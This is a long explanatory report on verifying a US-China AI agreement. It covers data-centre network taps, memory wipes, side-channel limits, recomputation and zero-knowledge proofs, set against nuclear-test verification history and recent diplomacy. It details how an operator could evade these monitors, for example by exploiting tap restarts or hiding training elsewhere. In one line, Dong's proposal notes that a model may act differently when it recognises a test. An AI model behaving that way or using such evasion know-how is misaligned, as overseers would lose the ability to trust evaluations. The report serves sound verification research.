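A server that had kept part of a model would have to recalculate the missing numbers. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* gave the server one millisecond to reply. The main processor could perform about 40,900 steps in that time, but needed at least 65,536 to recover a missing number. A hidden processor only 1.6 times as fast could reply in time, so the assessment would have to state the fastest processor for which the result holds, or the inspecting side would have to shorten the time limit.

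The number of requests needed depends on how much storage the operator might hide. If a server has 15 terabytes and the operator hides one, about 45 random requests give a 95% chance of detecting it. To detect a single hidden gigabyte with the same confidence, the inspecting side needs about 45,000 requests. At a millisecond each, the requests would take only 45 seconds, but the inspecting side must also calculate the correct answers beforehand.

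Amodo Design timed the filling of a single one-terabyte disk, which took about an hour and 35 minutes because the disk slowed down sharply after the first 12 gigabytes. Filling fifteen such disks one after another would take about 24 hours. The team also scaled up from smaller hardware to estimate that one tray of a modern server rack, without disks, would take 43 minutes. People have since repeated that the trial took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, but the original account doesn't support either figure as a measurement.

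The figure of 100 terabytes left unwiped can at most be an estimate for a larger system, because the trial's disk held only one terabyte. Amodo expects that a stripped-down operating system would leave less than one gigabyte impossible to wipe. In its most complete wipe, on a Raspberry Pi (a computer the size of a bank card), Amodo erased more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk.

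The parties also have to assess memory wiping together with the limit on link speed. A trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. The operator could send it out through Lucid's 125-megabyte-a-second link in just over two hours, so a daily wipe would only be an inconvenience. At 10 megabytes a second, sending it would take 28 hours, and the operator couldn't save the whole model between daily wipes.

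### How much could leak by other routes?

Both methods fail if the operator can send data out of the pod without using the monitored link. According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), metal enclosures, filters, jammers, sensors and inspections could reduce hidden communication to a few thousand bits a second. The parts for eight racks would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks, not counting guards. If inspectors also took racks apart, each inspection of ten racks might destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

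These figures are informed estimates made after three weeks of reading. MIRI had not built a prototype, and it suggests that the parties to an agreement would want to build and attack one before relying on it.

Even if the expectation is right, its significance depends on the size of the secret. The time needed to copy a secret is its size in bits divided by the speed of the channel. The table assumes 8 bits per parameter.

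| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1,000 bits a second | Time at 5,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 | 0.3 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| A one-page description of an algorithm | 16,000 | 16 seconds | 3 seconds |
| A model with 70 billion parameters | 560 billion | 18 years | 3.5 years |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 8 trillion | 250 years | 51 years |

The last row offers some reassurance to an American inspector who worries that a Chinese operator will smuggle out a new model, but the second row offers none to a Chinese operator who worries that the Americans' equipment will steal an algorithm. Assessors must also specify whether the limit applies to each pod or to the whole building. If 100 pods could each leak a different part of the trillion-parameter model at 1,000 bits a second, leaking the whole model would take two and a half years instead of 250.

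### Recomputation and compartmentalization

Recomputation has the best laboratory evidence of any method for checking what the chips did. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reproduced a small model's answers exactly. When answers can be reproduced exactly, the operator can't blame a mismatch on rounding.

That demonstration shows that an honest operator can pass, but not how often a dishonest one would fail. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a progress review by Amodo found that nobody had started red-team tests of recomputation. Amodo also judged that work on the security of the recomputing servers and the correct installation of network taps was behind schedule.

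If repeating the work gives the same answer, that shows the declared program produced the output, but not that the program was only running a finished model. If the work is repeated on the operator's hardware to protect the operator's secrets, inspectors can't read the program to find out.

Reuter and colleagues try to close this gap in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. Their check relies on the small size of ordinary inference jobs, and in outline it could run like this:

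1. The operator commits to a fixed program and a fixed set of weights.
2. It divides the recorded traffic into separate jobs, each with its own input and output. The parties set a maximum size for the inputs and outputs and a maximum amount of computing per job.
3. The inspecting side picks jobs at random. The operator has to reproduce each output from the fixed model and that job's input alone, without exceeding the limits.

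An ordinary conversation passes easily, but a step in a large training run should fail because it also needs the partly trained model from the previous step. Lucid's analysis assumes 8 to 16 bytes of such data per parameter, or 8 to 16 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. That is more than a million times the few megabytes needed to store a million words. An operator could compress the data or divide it among many jobs, but would have to make up for this very large difference.

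The proposal would close the gap for large training runs on the monitored chips if the paper is right that no training algorithm can evade the check, and if the network taps miss nothing. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a working version, so the detection rate is unknown.

It would not stop an operator from splitting the work between a monitored and a hidden data centre, which makes reinforcement learning difficult to police. Each attempt at a task is a small job for a fixed model, so it would pass, and the hidden data centre would do the part that fails. Reuter and colleagues aim to rule out frontier training inside the monitored data centre. The parties would still need a rule about how often the operator may load new weights.

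### Zero-knowledge proofs

Zero-knowledge proofs would keep the weights secret, but they take a lot of computation. In one informal test on very small models, proving that a committed model had produced one *token* (a word or part of a word) took over a million times as long as producing the token.

Proofs could still be practical because the operator needs to prove only a small sample. If it set aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs that need a million times as much computation as the original work, it could prove one token in a billion. The fleet of 200,000 chips mentioned earlier answers about 17 billion requests a day. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, its operator could prove about 17,000 tokens a day, so the 3,000 checks in the earlier sampling example would take just over four hours.

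A reader of the test results corrected this reasoning after talking to specialists. To produce one token, a model uses all the text before it, and the proof has to cover that text too. With 10,000 tokens of earlier text, the computation needed could rise by another factor of about 10,000. The operator could then prove fewer than two tokens a day, and 3,000 checks would take almost five years. Specialists expect better methods, so neither figure is a lasting limit.

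*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) supports the correction in general terms. It explains that input length and the number of parameters determine how much data a proof has to handle and whether the work fits on one device. Some overhead is easier to avoid. For instance, a model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, so the operator can calculate the commitment to them once and reuse it. A single figure for proof overhead therefore means little unless the assessors also state the model, the length of the text and the hardware.

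Some published proofs of this kind still cover only very short texts. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports experiments with 8 to 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Anchuri's method takes less work because it opens only a few entries in the record of a calculation, but its guarantee is more limited.

If an agreement allowed some declared training, the parties would also need proof that this training followed the rules. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that such proofs could replace developers' own reports of how much computing they used. But a proof about declared training would not rule out undeclared training on other chips.

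The methods also differ in what the inspecting side must trust, what it might learn, and what an innocent fault would look like.

| Method | What the inspecting side must trust | What it might learn | How an innocent fault could appear | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link limits | The limiter, the router and the guards | How much data each pod sends | Customers wait longer | Calculation |
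| Memory wiping | The time limit and the list of all memory | Almost nothing about the work | A broken disk gives a wrong or late reply | Small tests, scaled up |
| Recomputation on its own computer | That computer and the taps | Weights, code and requests, if the computer leaks | A missing setting causes a mismatch | Demonstration with a small model |
| Compartmentalization | The taps and the size limits | The size of each job | An unusual but permitted job exceeds a limit | Argument |
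| Zero-knowledge proofs | The taps and the proof system | Usually the model's architecture | The proof's arithmetic differs from the chip's | Proofs for short texts |

None of the results includes a false-alarm rate measured over months of normal work or a detection rate measured against a determined attacker. Without those two numbers, a government can't calculate whether a tool would deter its rival.

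### Paying someone to break it

Lucid Computing's testbed could start to supply them. It is in a government-funded research institute in Europe that already runs computers for its own users. Lucid is adding its equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 chips, to check claims about where the chips are, how the operator uses them, and which model they have loaded.

The institute's red team controls the test plan. Lucid doesn't see the plan in advance, so Lucid can't prepare the equipment for particular attacks. The two agreed to settle the rules for publishing results, including bad results, before testing starts. The project is due to last 18 months and has not yet reported any results.

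The published targets are a useful start, but none specifies what share of attacks the system should detect or how many false alarms it may raise. One target is to estimate the chips' work from their power use to within 10%. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of that size could hide the work of 10,000. The other targets are to detect when someone moves a chip without permission, to detect traffic above an agreed limit, and to repair every serious flaw that the red team finds.

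Lucid Computing acknowledges that sixteen chips are far fewer than a frontier data centre uses, that nobody has solved how to expand the system to 100,000, and that the system can't detect computers the operator hasn't declared. The company says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Because the institute has agreed to have the equipment installed, the trial also won't show whether a foreign team could install it correctly in a building whose owner was trying to deceive them.

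Lucid plans to build a version of its link limits for testing at a partner's site. The 350-fold slowdown is only a calculation, so a red team could start by training a small model with and without the limits, using the best methods it can find, and comparing the times. This would show whether the calculation is roughly right for small models, though not whether it holds at 60 trillion parameters.

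### Has anyone repeated the results?

Most of these figures come from the people who designed the tools. Amodo measured its own memory wipes, Lucid published its own slowdown estimate, and the research on exact recomputation and compartmentalization also reports results for its own designs. No one appears to have independently replicated any of these figures.

Self-reported results can be right, and developers sometimes correct their own mistakes. Amodo Design published a correction after it found that its original calculation of wiping times had left out part of the security requirement. But outsiders can find this kind of mistake only if they have the method and the data, and a rival government would want its own specialists to look for it.

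*Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* makes some of that work easier. Its release includes source code, 142 software tests, the raw results and finished proofs. Someone with these files can confirm that the proofs are valid. Regenerating the mathematical statement from the original model is a separate, harder task, and the paper lists the files needed for each. In a replication for a treaty, a second team should also write its own program from the published description, because reusing the same code would repeat its errors.

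Replicators should also change one condition at a time. They could test memory wiping with faster disks or a different processor, and recomputation on Huawei's chips. A result that holds only on the original team's equipment may still be valuable, but assessors have to report that limit.

### How to publish a weakness

If the institute discovers how to fool Lucid's power estimate, other builders need to know about it, but a detailed account could help someone use the same trick elsewhere. A public notice could give the information that people need to judge the tool:

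- which claim and which versions the weakness affects
- how much access, skill and time an attacker would need
- how much computing the attacker could hide, or how much data the equipment could leak
- whether a repair exists, and who has tested it

The notice can leave out the attack program, the exact settings and the order of the steps. The builder and both governments should receive the full report at the same time, because a government that learned of a weakness first could exploit it. The institute could also publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report, so that anyone could later check that it hadn't been rewritten to make the weakness look smaller.

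Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Equipment in guarded data centres may take longer to replace, but a fixed deadline still prevents a builder from keeping a failure secret indefinitely. Until a repair is ready, the assessors can lower or withdraw the stated detection rate without explaining the attack.

Complete openness about what a sensor can detect would let a cheat stay just below the threshold. MIRI suggests that inspectors might tell an operator the minimum sensitivity of their sensors but not how much better they really are. This could deter cheating, but the operator would be right to object to a foreign sensor with secret abilities, which might pick up more than the parties agreed. It would be easier for both sides to accept a fully documented sensor, with inspectors keeping secret only when and where they will use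 it.

### Why a passed test is not proof

A red team that tries 60 disguises and fails each time has learned how the tool responds to disguises like those. But a hostile government would read the results, build a copy of the tool, and look for a method the red team hadn't tried, rather than choose at random from the same collection.

Two teams that work separately can at least estimate how many weaknesses they have both missed, using a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two thirds of the weaknesses on the second team's list. If it also found two thirds of all weaknesses, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. If only three appeared on both lists, the same calculation would give a total of about 100, and the teams would have found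 32 of them.

The true number of weaknesses is probably higher than the estimate, because both teams will tend to miss the ones that are harder to find. The estimate is more reliable if the teams have different training and employers. If neither team finds anything, the method gives no estimate, and the assessors can only report the teams' effort, budget and access.

A method can look sound for years before its weaknesses are found. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which a developer records stages of a training run and a checker repeats parts of it. Fang and colleagues published a security analysis of the method in 2023. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a related check for fine-tuning, cites that analysis as a reason to be careful about what repeating training steps establishes. If two governments had relied on proof-of-learning in 2022, they might have needed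 a replacement a year later, so an agreement should say what happens to the computers until a replacement is ready.

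## How can two delegations assess a tool together?

In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study whether anyone could detect secret nuclear tests under a test ban. American and Chinese experts assessing an AI monitor together would have a similar task, and they could learn from what went wrong there.

### The Geneva experts of 1958

The Western experts came from the United States, Britain, Canada and France, and the Eastern experts came from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Western group, which included William Penney, the head of Britain's bomb programme. Yevgeny Fedorov, a geophysicist, led the Eastern group. The Soviet Union also sent a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, but the Americans regarded the meeting as scientific and sent no diplomat of similar rank.

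The experts had to study methods of detection, and taking part did not commit any government to a test ban. After seven weeks they agreed on a worldwide network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land and about ten ships. The posts would record sound waves, radio pulses and tremors, and collect radioactive dust. The Americans had first wanted about 650 posts and the Soviets 100 to 110, and a British proposal settled the difference. So although the number appeared in a technical report, it was partly a bargain about how much risk to accept.

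Underground tests were the hardest problem because they resemble earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Seismologists can therefore tell them apart by the direction in which the ground first moves at several stations, but background noise often hides that first movement. The experts expected the network to identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like possible explosions of about that size, and that inspectors might have to visit the sites.

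Most of what the experts knew about tremors from underground nuclear explosions came from one American test of 1.7 kilotons. In October 1958, two months after they had finished, the United States carried out several more. The first movement of the ground was harder to read than expected, and an explosion of a given size produced weaker tremors than expected, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions. American scientists now thought the network could identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. When the American delegation presented the new data in January 1959, the Soviets suspected the Americans of trying to back out of what the experts had agreed, and refused to discuss the data for months.

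Then Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a bomb in a large underground cavity could produce tremors 300 times weaker than usual. Experts from both sides met again in late 1959 and could not agree on how to interpret the evidence, so they issued separate statements. President Eisenhower blamed "politically guided" Soviet experts. The treaty the governments signed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

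The 1958 report gave a range for unidentified earthquakes, but its main conclusion, that an effective control system was "technically feasible", did not make clear how much of the underground estimate rested on a single explosion. The governments also had no agreed way to reopen the report's findings, so new data looked like a broken promise. If the experts had said that the threshold might be from five to 20 kilotons, and that they would meet again after the next tests, the October results would have been less of a shock.

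### From shared data to shared experiments

Later scientists chose narrower tasks. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament committee in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. The group did not have to decide whether a test ban would be verifiable or whether anyone had cheated, which helped it keep working for twenty years, even when the superpowers had broken off their nuclear arms talks.

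The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In late 1984, 37 countries spent two months exchanging basic measurements, such as the time and strength of each tremor. In 1991 the participants exchanged recordings of the seismic waves, and centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed them. A third trial, which began in 1995, became the prototype for the network that now sends data to Vienna. The group could correct its design between trials because no treaty yet depended on it.

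Scientists outside government moved faster. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the main American and Soviet nuclear test sites. By July American scientists were recording tremors in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site. The Soviet Union had then suspended its tests. When it resumed them in 1987, it required the scientists to switch off their instruments during each test.

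The stations still produced useful evidence about the rock, which mattered in a dispute between the governments. A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. But tremors travel better through the old, hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan than through the rock under Nevada. The same explosion registers a magnitude about 0.35 higher there. Magnitude rises by about 0.75 when the size of an explosion increases tenfold, so ignoring the difference would inflate the estimated size by a factor of

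10^(0.35/0.75) ≈ 2.9

A legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440 kilotons. American officials already corrected for part of this difference, but specialists disagreed about how large the correction should be.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out the Joint Verification Experiment. Specialists from each country first visited the other's test site. The United States then set off a nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and the Soviet Union set one off at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both countries planned for yields of 100 to 150 kilotons, and each measured both explosions with its own instruments.

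The Americans' preferred method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electronic pulses measured how quickly it shortened. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster. The Soviets brought similar equipment but preferred seismic measurements, so both countries also recorded the tremors. They exchanged data on earlier explosions, including their sizes, so that each could calibrate its seismic estimates for the other country's rock.

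Two years later the governments signed a verification protocol for the 1974 treaty. The protocol allowed both methods for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. To address the risk that a foreign instrument so close to a bomb might pick up secrets, it required the inspecting side to bring two identical sets of equipment. The host chose which one to use and could examine the other. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test that October, so American inspectors never used their equipment there under the treaty.

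### Six steps for a network tap

The procedure below combines these precedents with the nuclear laboratories' methods. No government has tried it on an AI monitor. In the hypothetical example, an American and a Chinese team have each built a tap like Cankaya's from the same specification. The tap copies the traffic on an optical fibre and sends out only fingerprints of it. All the numbers are invented.

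1. The delegations agree on the claim and the adversary. The tap should reveal at least 95% of attempts to send ten megabytes or more past it, while leaking no more than 100 hidden bits a second. The adversary is a government that controls the building and has practised on copies of the tap for a year. As in 1958, taking part commits neither government to an agreement.

2. They exchange designs and background data. These include circuit diagrams, purchase records, known faults, and details of the network equipment to which the tap will connect. A tap designed around Nvidia's equipment might misread traffic from Huawei's, much as a formula from Nevada gave the wrong answer in Kazakhstan. The precedents are the site visits and the exchange of earlier test data in 1988.

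3. They choose units at random. Each team delivers 20 identical taps. The other picks some for the joint tests and some to take apart at home, and both sides seal the rest as spares. This extends the two-set rule in the 1990 protocol, with more copies so that a cheat has less chance of getting an altered one into use.

4. They test the taps in both countries. Splitters connect both versions to the same fibre in a data centre in Virginia, and later to one in Guizhou. The servers run only models whose weights are already public, one American and one Chinese. After 30 days of ordinary work, each team tries to send data past the other's tap at times it has fixed in advance with a cryptographic commitment. In 1988, too, both sides' instruments measured the same event on each side's territory.

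5. Each side's red team attacks the taps in private for three months. It can use any method and doesn't have to explain it. The 1958 experts had no such teams, and Latter's cavity became an issue only after they had reported. The closest precedent is the Los Alamos procedure, in which the inspecting side takes some copies home for any test it likes.

6. The delegations publish what they agree on, where they disagree and when they will review the results. The eight-point assessment described earlier could serve as the form. The experts of 1959 published separate statements because their talks had failed, but the delegations can plan from the start to publish both views. The review date follows the practice of the Group of Scientific Experts, which treated each trial as preparation for the next.

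The published results might look like this:

| Question | American finding | Chinese finding | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many of 200 attempts to send data past the tap did it reveal? | 197 | 197 | Agreed, and all three failures happened while the tap was restarting |
| How many false alarms were there in 30 days? | 4 | 4 | Agreed, and all four came from a loose connector |
| How much hidden data could the tap leak? | 40 bits a second | 900 bits a second | Disputed, with both calculations attached |
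| Does it work at twice the tested traffic speed? | Probably | Unknown | Not tested |

The claim has failed against the agreed adversary, even though the tap revealed 98.5% of the attempts and the requirement was 95%. An operator who has read the results could wait for a restart, or cause one, and then send everything past the tap unnoticed. The delegations should report the restart problem before the percentage, and the teams should fix it and test again.

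The disagreement about leakage matters mainly for large secrets that will still be valuable in 20 years. Copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take about 440 years at the American estimate and about 20 at the Chinese one, while an encryption key would leak within seconds at either rate. The disagreement also matters for the formal claim, because only the American estimate is below 100 bits a second. The delegations could agree on an experiment to narrow the gap, such as measuring the leak with and without random delays in the forwarding station.

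They could review the results after a year, or sooner if a team changes the tap or someone shows how to defeat it. New evidence would then be a normal reason to meet, so neither side would have to accuse the other of going back on an agreement.

### Who should take part, and what would they hold back?

No single profession can do all of this, and each has reasons to influence the result.

| Participants | What they contribute | What could bias them | What they would withhold |
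|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats | They turn a political aim into a claim to test | They may want a result that suits the negotiations | The lowest detection rate their government would accept |
| Chip and network engineers | They design the tests and explain faults | They may defend a design they helped to create | Unpublished chip designs |
| Security agencies | They decide what visitors may see and run the private attacks | They may want to keep a weakness for their own use | Attack methods, and what they know about the rival's data centres |
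| Companies | They provide servers and know how these behave in daily use | They may gain or lose sales | Trade secrets, customers' data and flaws they have not repaired |

Diplomats should be present when the delegations write the claim, because deciding how much cheating to tolerate is a political choice. In 1958 the American scientists made part of that choice while bargaining over the number of posts, with less diplomatic help than the Soviets had. Diplomats should not interfere with the measurements, but they should decide at the end whether the tool is good enough for an agreement.

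The role of companies is harder to decide. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official, points out that companies are usually not invited to intergovernmental talks, although the private sector largely invented AI. Governments could test nuclear instruments at their own sites, but a realistic test of a tap needs the help of whoever runs the servers. Companies could supply equipment and answer technical questions without signing the findings. The delegations should disclose which companies paid for any of the work, because a finding that a tap works only with certain servers could be worth billions of dollars to their maker.

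Security agencies would probably want to keep their specialists' names secret and might present them as engineers. The delegations should therefore assume that intelligence officers will attend, and limit what any visitor can see. They could hold the tests in a building that contains only the test equipment, which would also save the host from explaining the layout of a working data centre.

The two sides don't have to disclose everything, but they should say what they have held back. If the Chinese delegation refused to provide the design of a Huawei network switch, the delegations could say in the joint statement that they had judged the tap's performance with that switch only from external tests. They could do the same if the American delegation withheld the design of an Nvidia part. If the statement didn't mention the gap, a reader could assume that both sides had approved the part.

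### Exaggerated and hidden weaknesses

A government that dislikes an agreement can ask its experts to find so many faults in the equipment that negotiations stall. Soviet scientists thought the Americans were doing this in 1959. Some of the Americans who warned about underground cavities did oppose a test ban, but their motives didn't show whether the warning was correct. In 1966, the United States set off a small nuclear explosion in a cavity in Mississippi, and the tremors were about 70 times weaker than normal. The effect was real and a serious problem for seismologists, though smaller than Latter's figure of 300 had suggested.

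The delegations could require anyone who claims a weakness to state how large it is and what an attacker would need to exploit it. A claim that the tap might leak secrets through its laser would count as an untested concern, and would become a finding once a team had demonstrated, for example, that the tap leaks 40 bits a second to someone with a sensor in the next room.

Demonstrating an attack could reveal how it works. The delegations could partly avoid this by testing only whether the attack succeeds. To show that the American tap leaks, the Chinese team would first connect its sensor and receiver. The Americans would then send a random 1,000-bit number through the fibre without telling the Chinese what it was. If the Chinese team could later repeat the number, there would have to be a leak, because nobody could guess a number that long. The Chinese wouldn't have to say which signal they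 had measured. The Americans might still work it out from recordings of the test, so a team with a very valuable method would probably refuse to demonstrate it.

A government that wants the agreement, or wants to break it later, may instead keep quiet about a weakness. Its incentives depend on the type of flaw. The American tap would monitor Chinese data centres, so Chinese specialists would readily report that it leaks Chinese secrets but would have much less reason to report that it can miss Chinese traffic. American specialists would be in the same position with the Chinese tap. Each side should therefore do most of the work of finding out how its own tap could miss traffic, and should not be reassured if its rival reports no such flaws.

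A flaw in the common specification is different, because it affects both taps. Suppose a government would gain 20, in arbitrary units, by exploiting the flaw, and would lose 30 if its rival exploited it too. If the chance that the rival finds the flaw is *p*, keeping it secret is worth

20 − 30*p*

This is positive when *p* is below two thirds. Adding independent testers raises *p*, so inviting universities and offering public rewards makes secrecy less attractive even if neither government's own red team becomes more honest.

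A third party could also check the red teams by secretly putting ten flaws into some of the units. A team that reported only two would be either weak or dishonest, and the delegations should give little weight to its assurance that it had found nothing else. A clever team could report all ten and still hide another flaw it knew about, so the check measures skill better than honesty.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

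Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same content but refers to artificial intelligence, while the Americans refer to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

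Officials had already discussed AI during trade negotiations that month. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue of its kind under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the discussion and that both sides confirmed 27 November for the next one.

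As of early December, neither government appears to have said whether that meeting took place, who attended or whether anyone raised verification. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported that Bessent, speaking before the meeting was due, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could lead to verification, but governments can compare testing methods for years without checking whether either one uses them.

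Public statements also do not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the channel works, it could help with verification, because the governments will need a quick way to ask about an alarm. But a warning that a government sends about its own models is still an unverified claim.

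The presidents did not work out the details when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said that at least minimal safeguards would be positive, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). They reportedly agreed that humans should take part in military decisions, but no written statement after the talks included this (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). That agreement would be a poor first subject for a joint assessment, because a network tap can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

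Placing the dialogue under the trade mechanism gives it senior leaders and regular meetings but also exposes it to disputes about chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). If the same officials handled a tap's test results, either side could delay the results to win concessions on tariffs or export licences. A separate technical group with a narrow mandate would be better protected, though no group could be completely isolated from the rivalry. The Group of Scientific Experts, for example, held its 1984 trial while the superpowers were not negotiating about nuclear weapons.

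Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Reuters. They could create such a group in a few sentences, but they would need to specify what it should test. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

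### Chinese proposals and unofficial talks

In the most relevant Chinese proposal, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026) of Tsinghua University argues that rivals should cooperate without waiting for trust, as Cold War governments did when they used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide which abilities of a model to test, what evidence to require before its release, and how outsiders could check that evidence without seeing the model's weights.

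Dong also writes that Beijing can't separate safety tests based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington finds little reassurance in a Chinese safety pledge that outsiders can't verify. Dong therefore argues that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed". It must be continuous because developers update models quickly, which would soon make a certificate from a single test out of date, and because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

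The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes a narrower agenda in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with the two governments discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Both proposals focus on models more than on data centres, so a network tap would be a new subject for the official dialogue. The tap could still support Dong's idea of tamper-evident records that show which model ran.

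Which claim the delegations test first could decide whether Chinese experts take part. At a recent forum in Hong Kong, several prominent Chinese experts rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown but supported working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. One of them, Gong Ke, preferred safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. These experts might see a test of the claim "no new training" as preparation for a slowdown, while "this is the model that passed the safety tests" would suit their own proposals. The same tap could provide evidence for either claim, so the delegations could begin with the second and leave the dispute about slowing down to their governments.

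Experts outside government have been talking for longer. Brookings and Tsinghua have held a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Such meetings, known as Track II dialogues, let experts explore ideas that their governments can later adopt or disown. Hass says some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others moved things forward quickly. Edelman says the dialogue rests on shared interests, without mutual trust, and that both countries worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for biological or cyber attacks.

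Joint equipment testing made the 1986 stations so valuable, but nothing public suggests that the Brookings-Tsinghua participants have done any. A university in each country could now build taps from a published specification, exchange them with the other, and test them on its own servers with public models. They would need legal advice first, since US export rules or Chinese data laws could restrict what they send each other. The universities could find many of the ordinary faults before official delegations met, and their governments could disown the project if it failed.

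University servers don't hold the secrets that make a real inspection difficult, so a successful trial on them would be little evidence that either government would allow the tap in a commercial or military data centre. The Soviet Union allowed American seismometers near its test site while it had no explosions to hide, and had them switched off when it resumed testing.

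## What would a credible tool leave unsettled?

Suppose American and Chinese specialists have tested a network tap together, repaired its faults and recommended it to their governments. The tap still records only the traffic on its own fibre, whereas a seismometer can record a large explosion thousands of kilometres away. If a government keeps some of its chips in an undeclared building, it can train a forbidden model on them for years while every tap in the declared buildings correctly reports "compliant". To rule this out, the parties have to account for the chips, wherever they are.

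### How many chips could a government hide?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes one of the few public estimates. The project is a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

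Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes three steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that every chip goes to a licensed customer.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.
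3. Owners move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that both sides can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare.

Alexander reports that about 98.5% of existing chips are expected to be traced under the plan. In a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo said that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. The plan's supplement on covert projects, quoted by a reader who questioned the AI Futures Project, estimates how much a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the agreement. It gives 80% confidence to a range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power diverted without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate for the diverted computing power is equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

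Alexander's figure leaves 1.5% of chips untraced, which is just outside this range, so it may be a different quantity. More importantly, the percentages are shares of different totals. Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's computing power. If China owned a tenth of the world's computing power, 1.4% of the world total would equal 14% of China's share.

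Investigators would start with poor records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Even legal purchases are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's purchases of the older A100 chip at about 198,000, but this is among its least certain figures because Nvidia made the chip for the world market.

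The buyer of a smuggled chip may use it openly in an ordinary commercial data centre. But Nvidia's records won't lead investigators to it, and the owner may not want to explain where it came from. Washington could encourage full declarations by promising not to punish anyone for past smuggling, though this would reward the smugglers.

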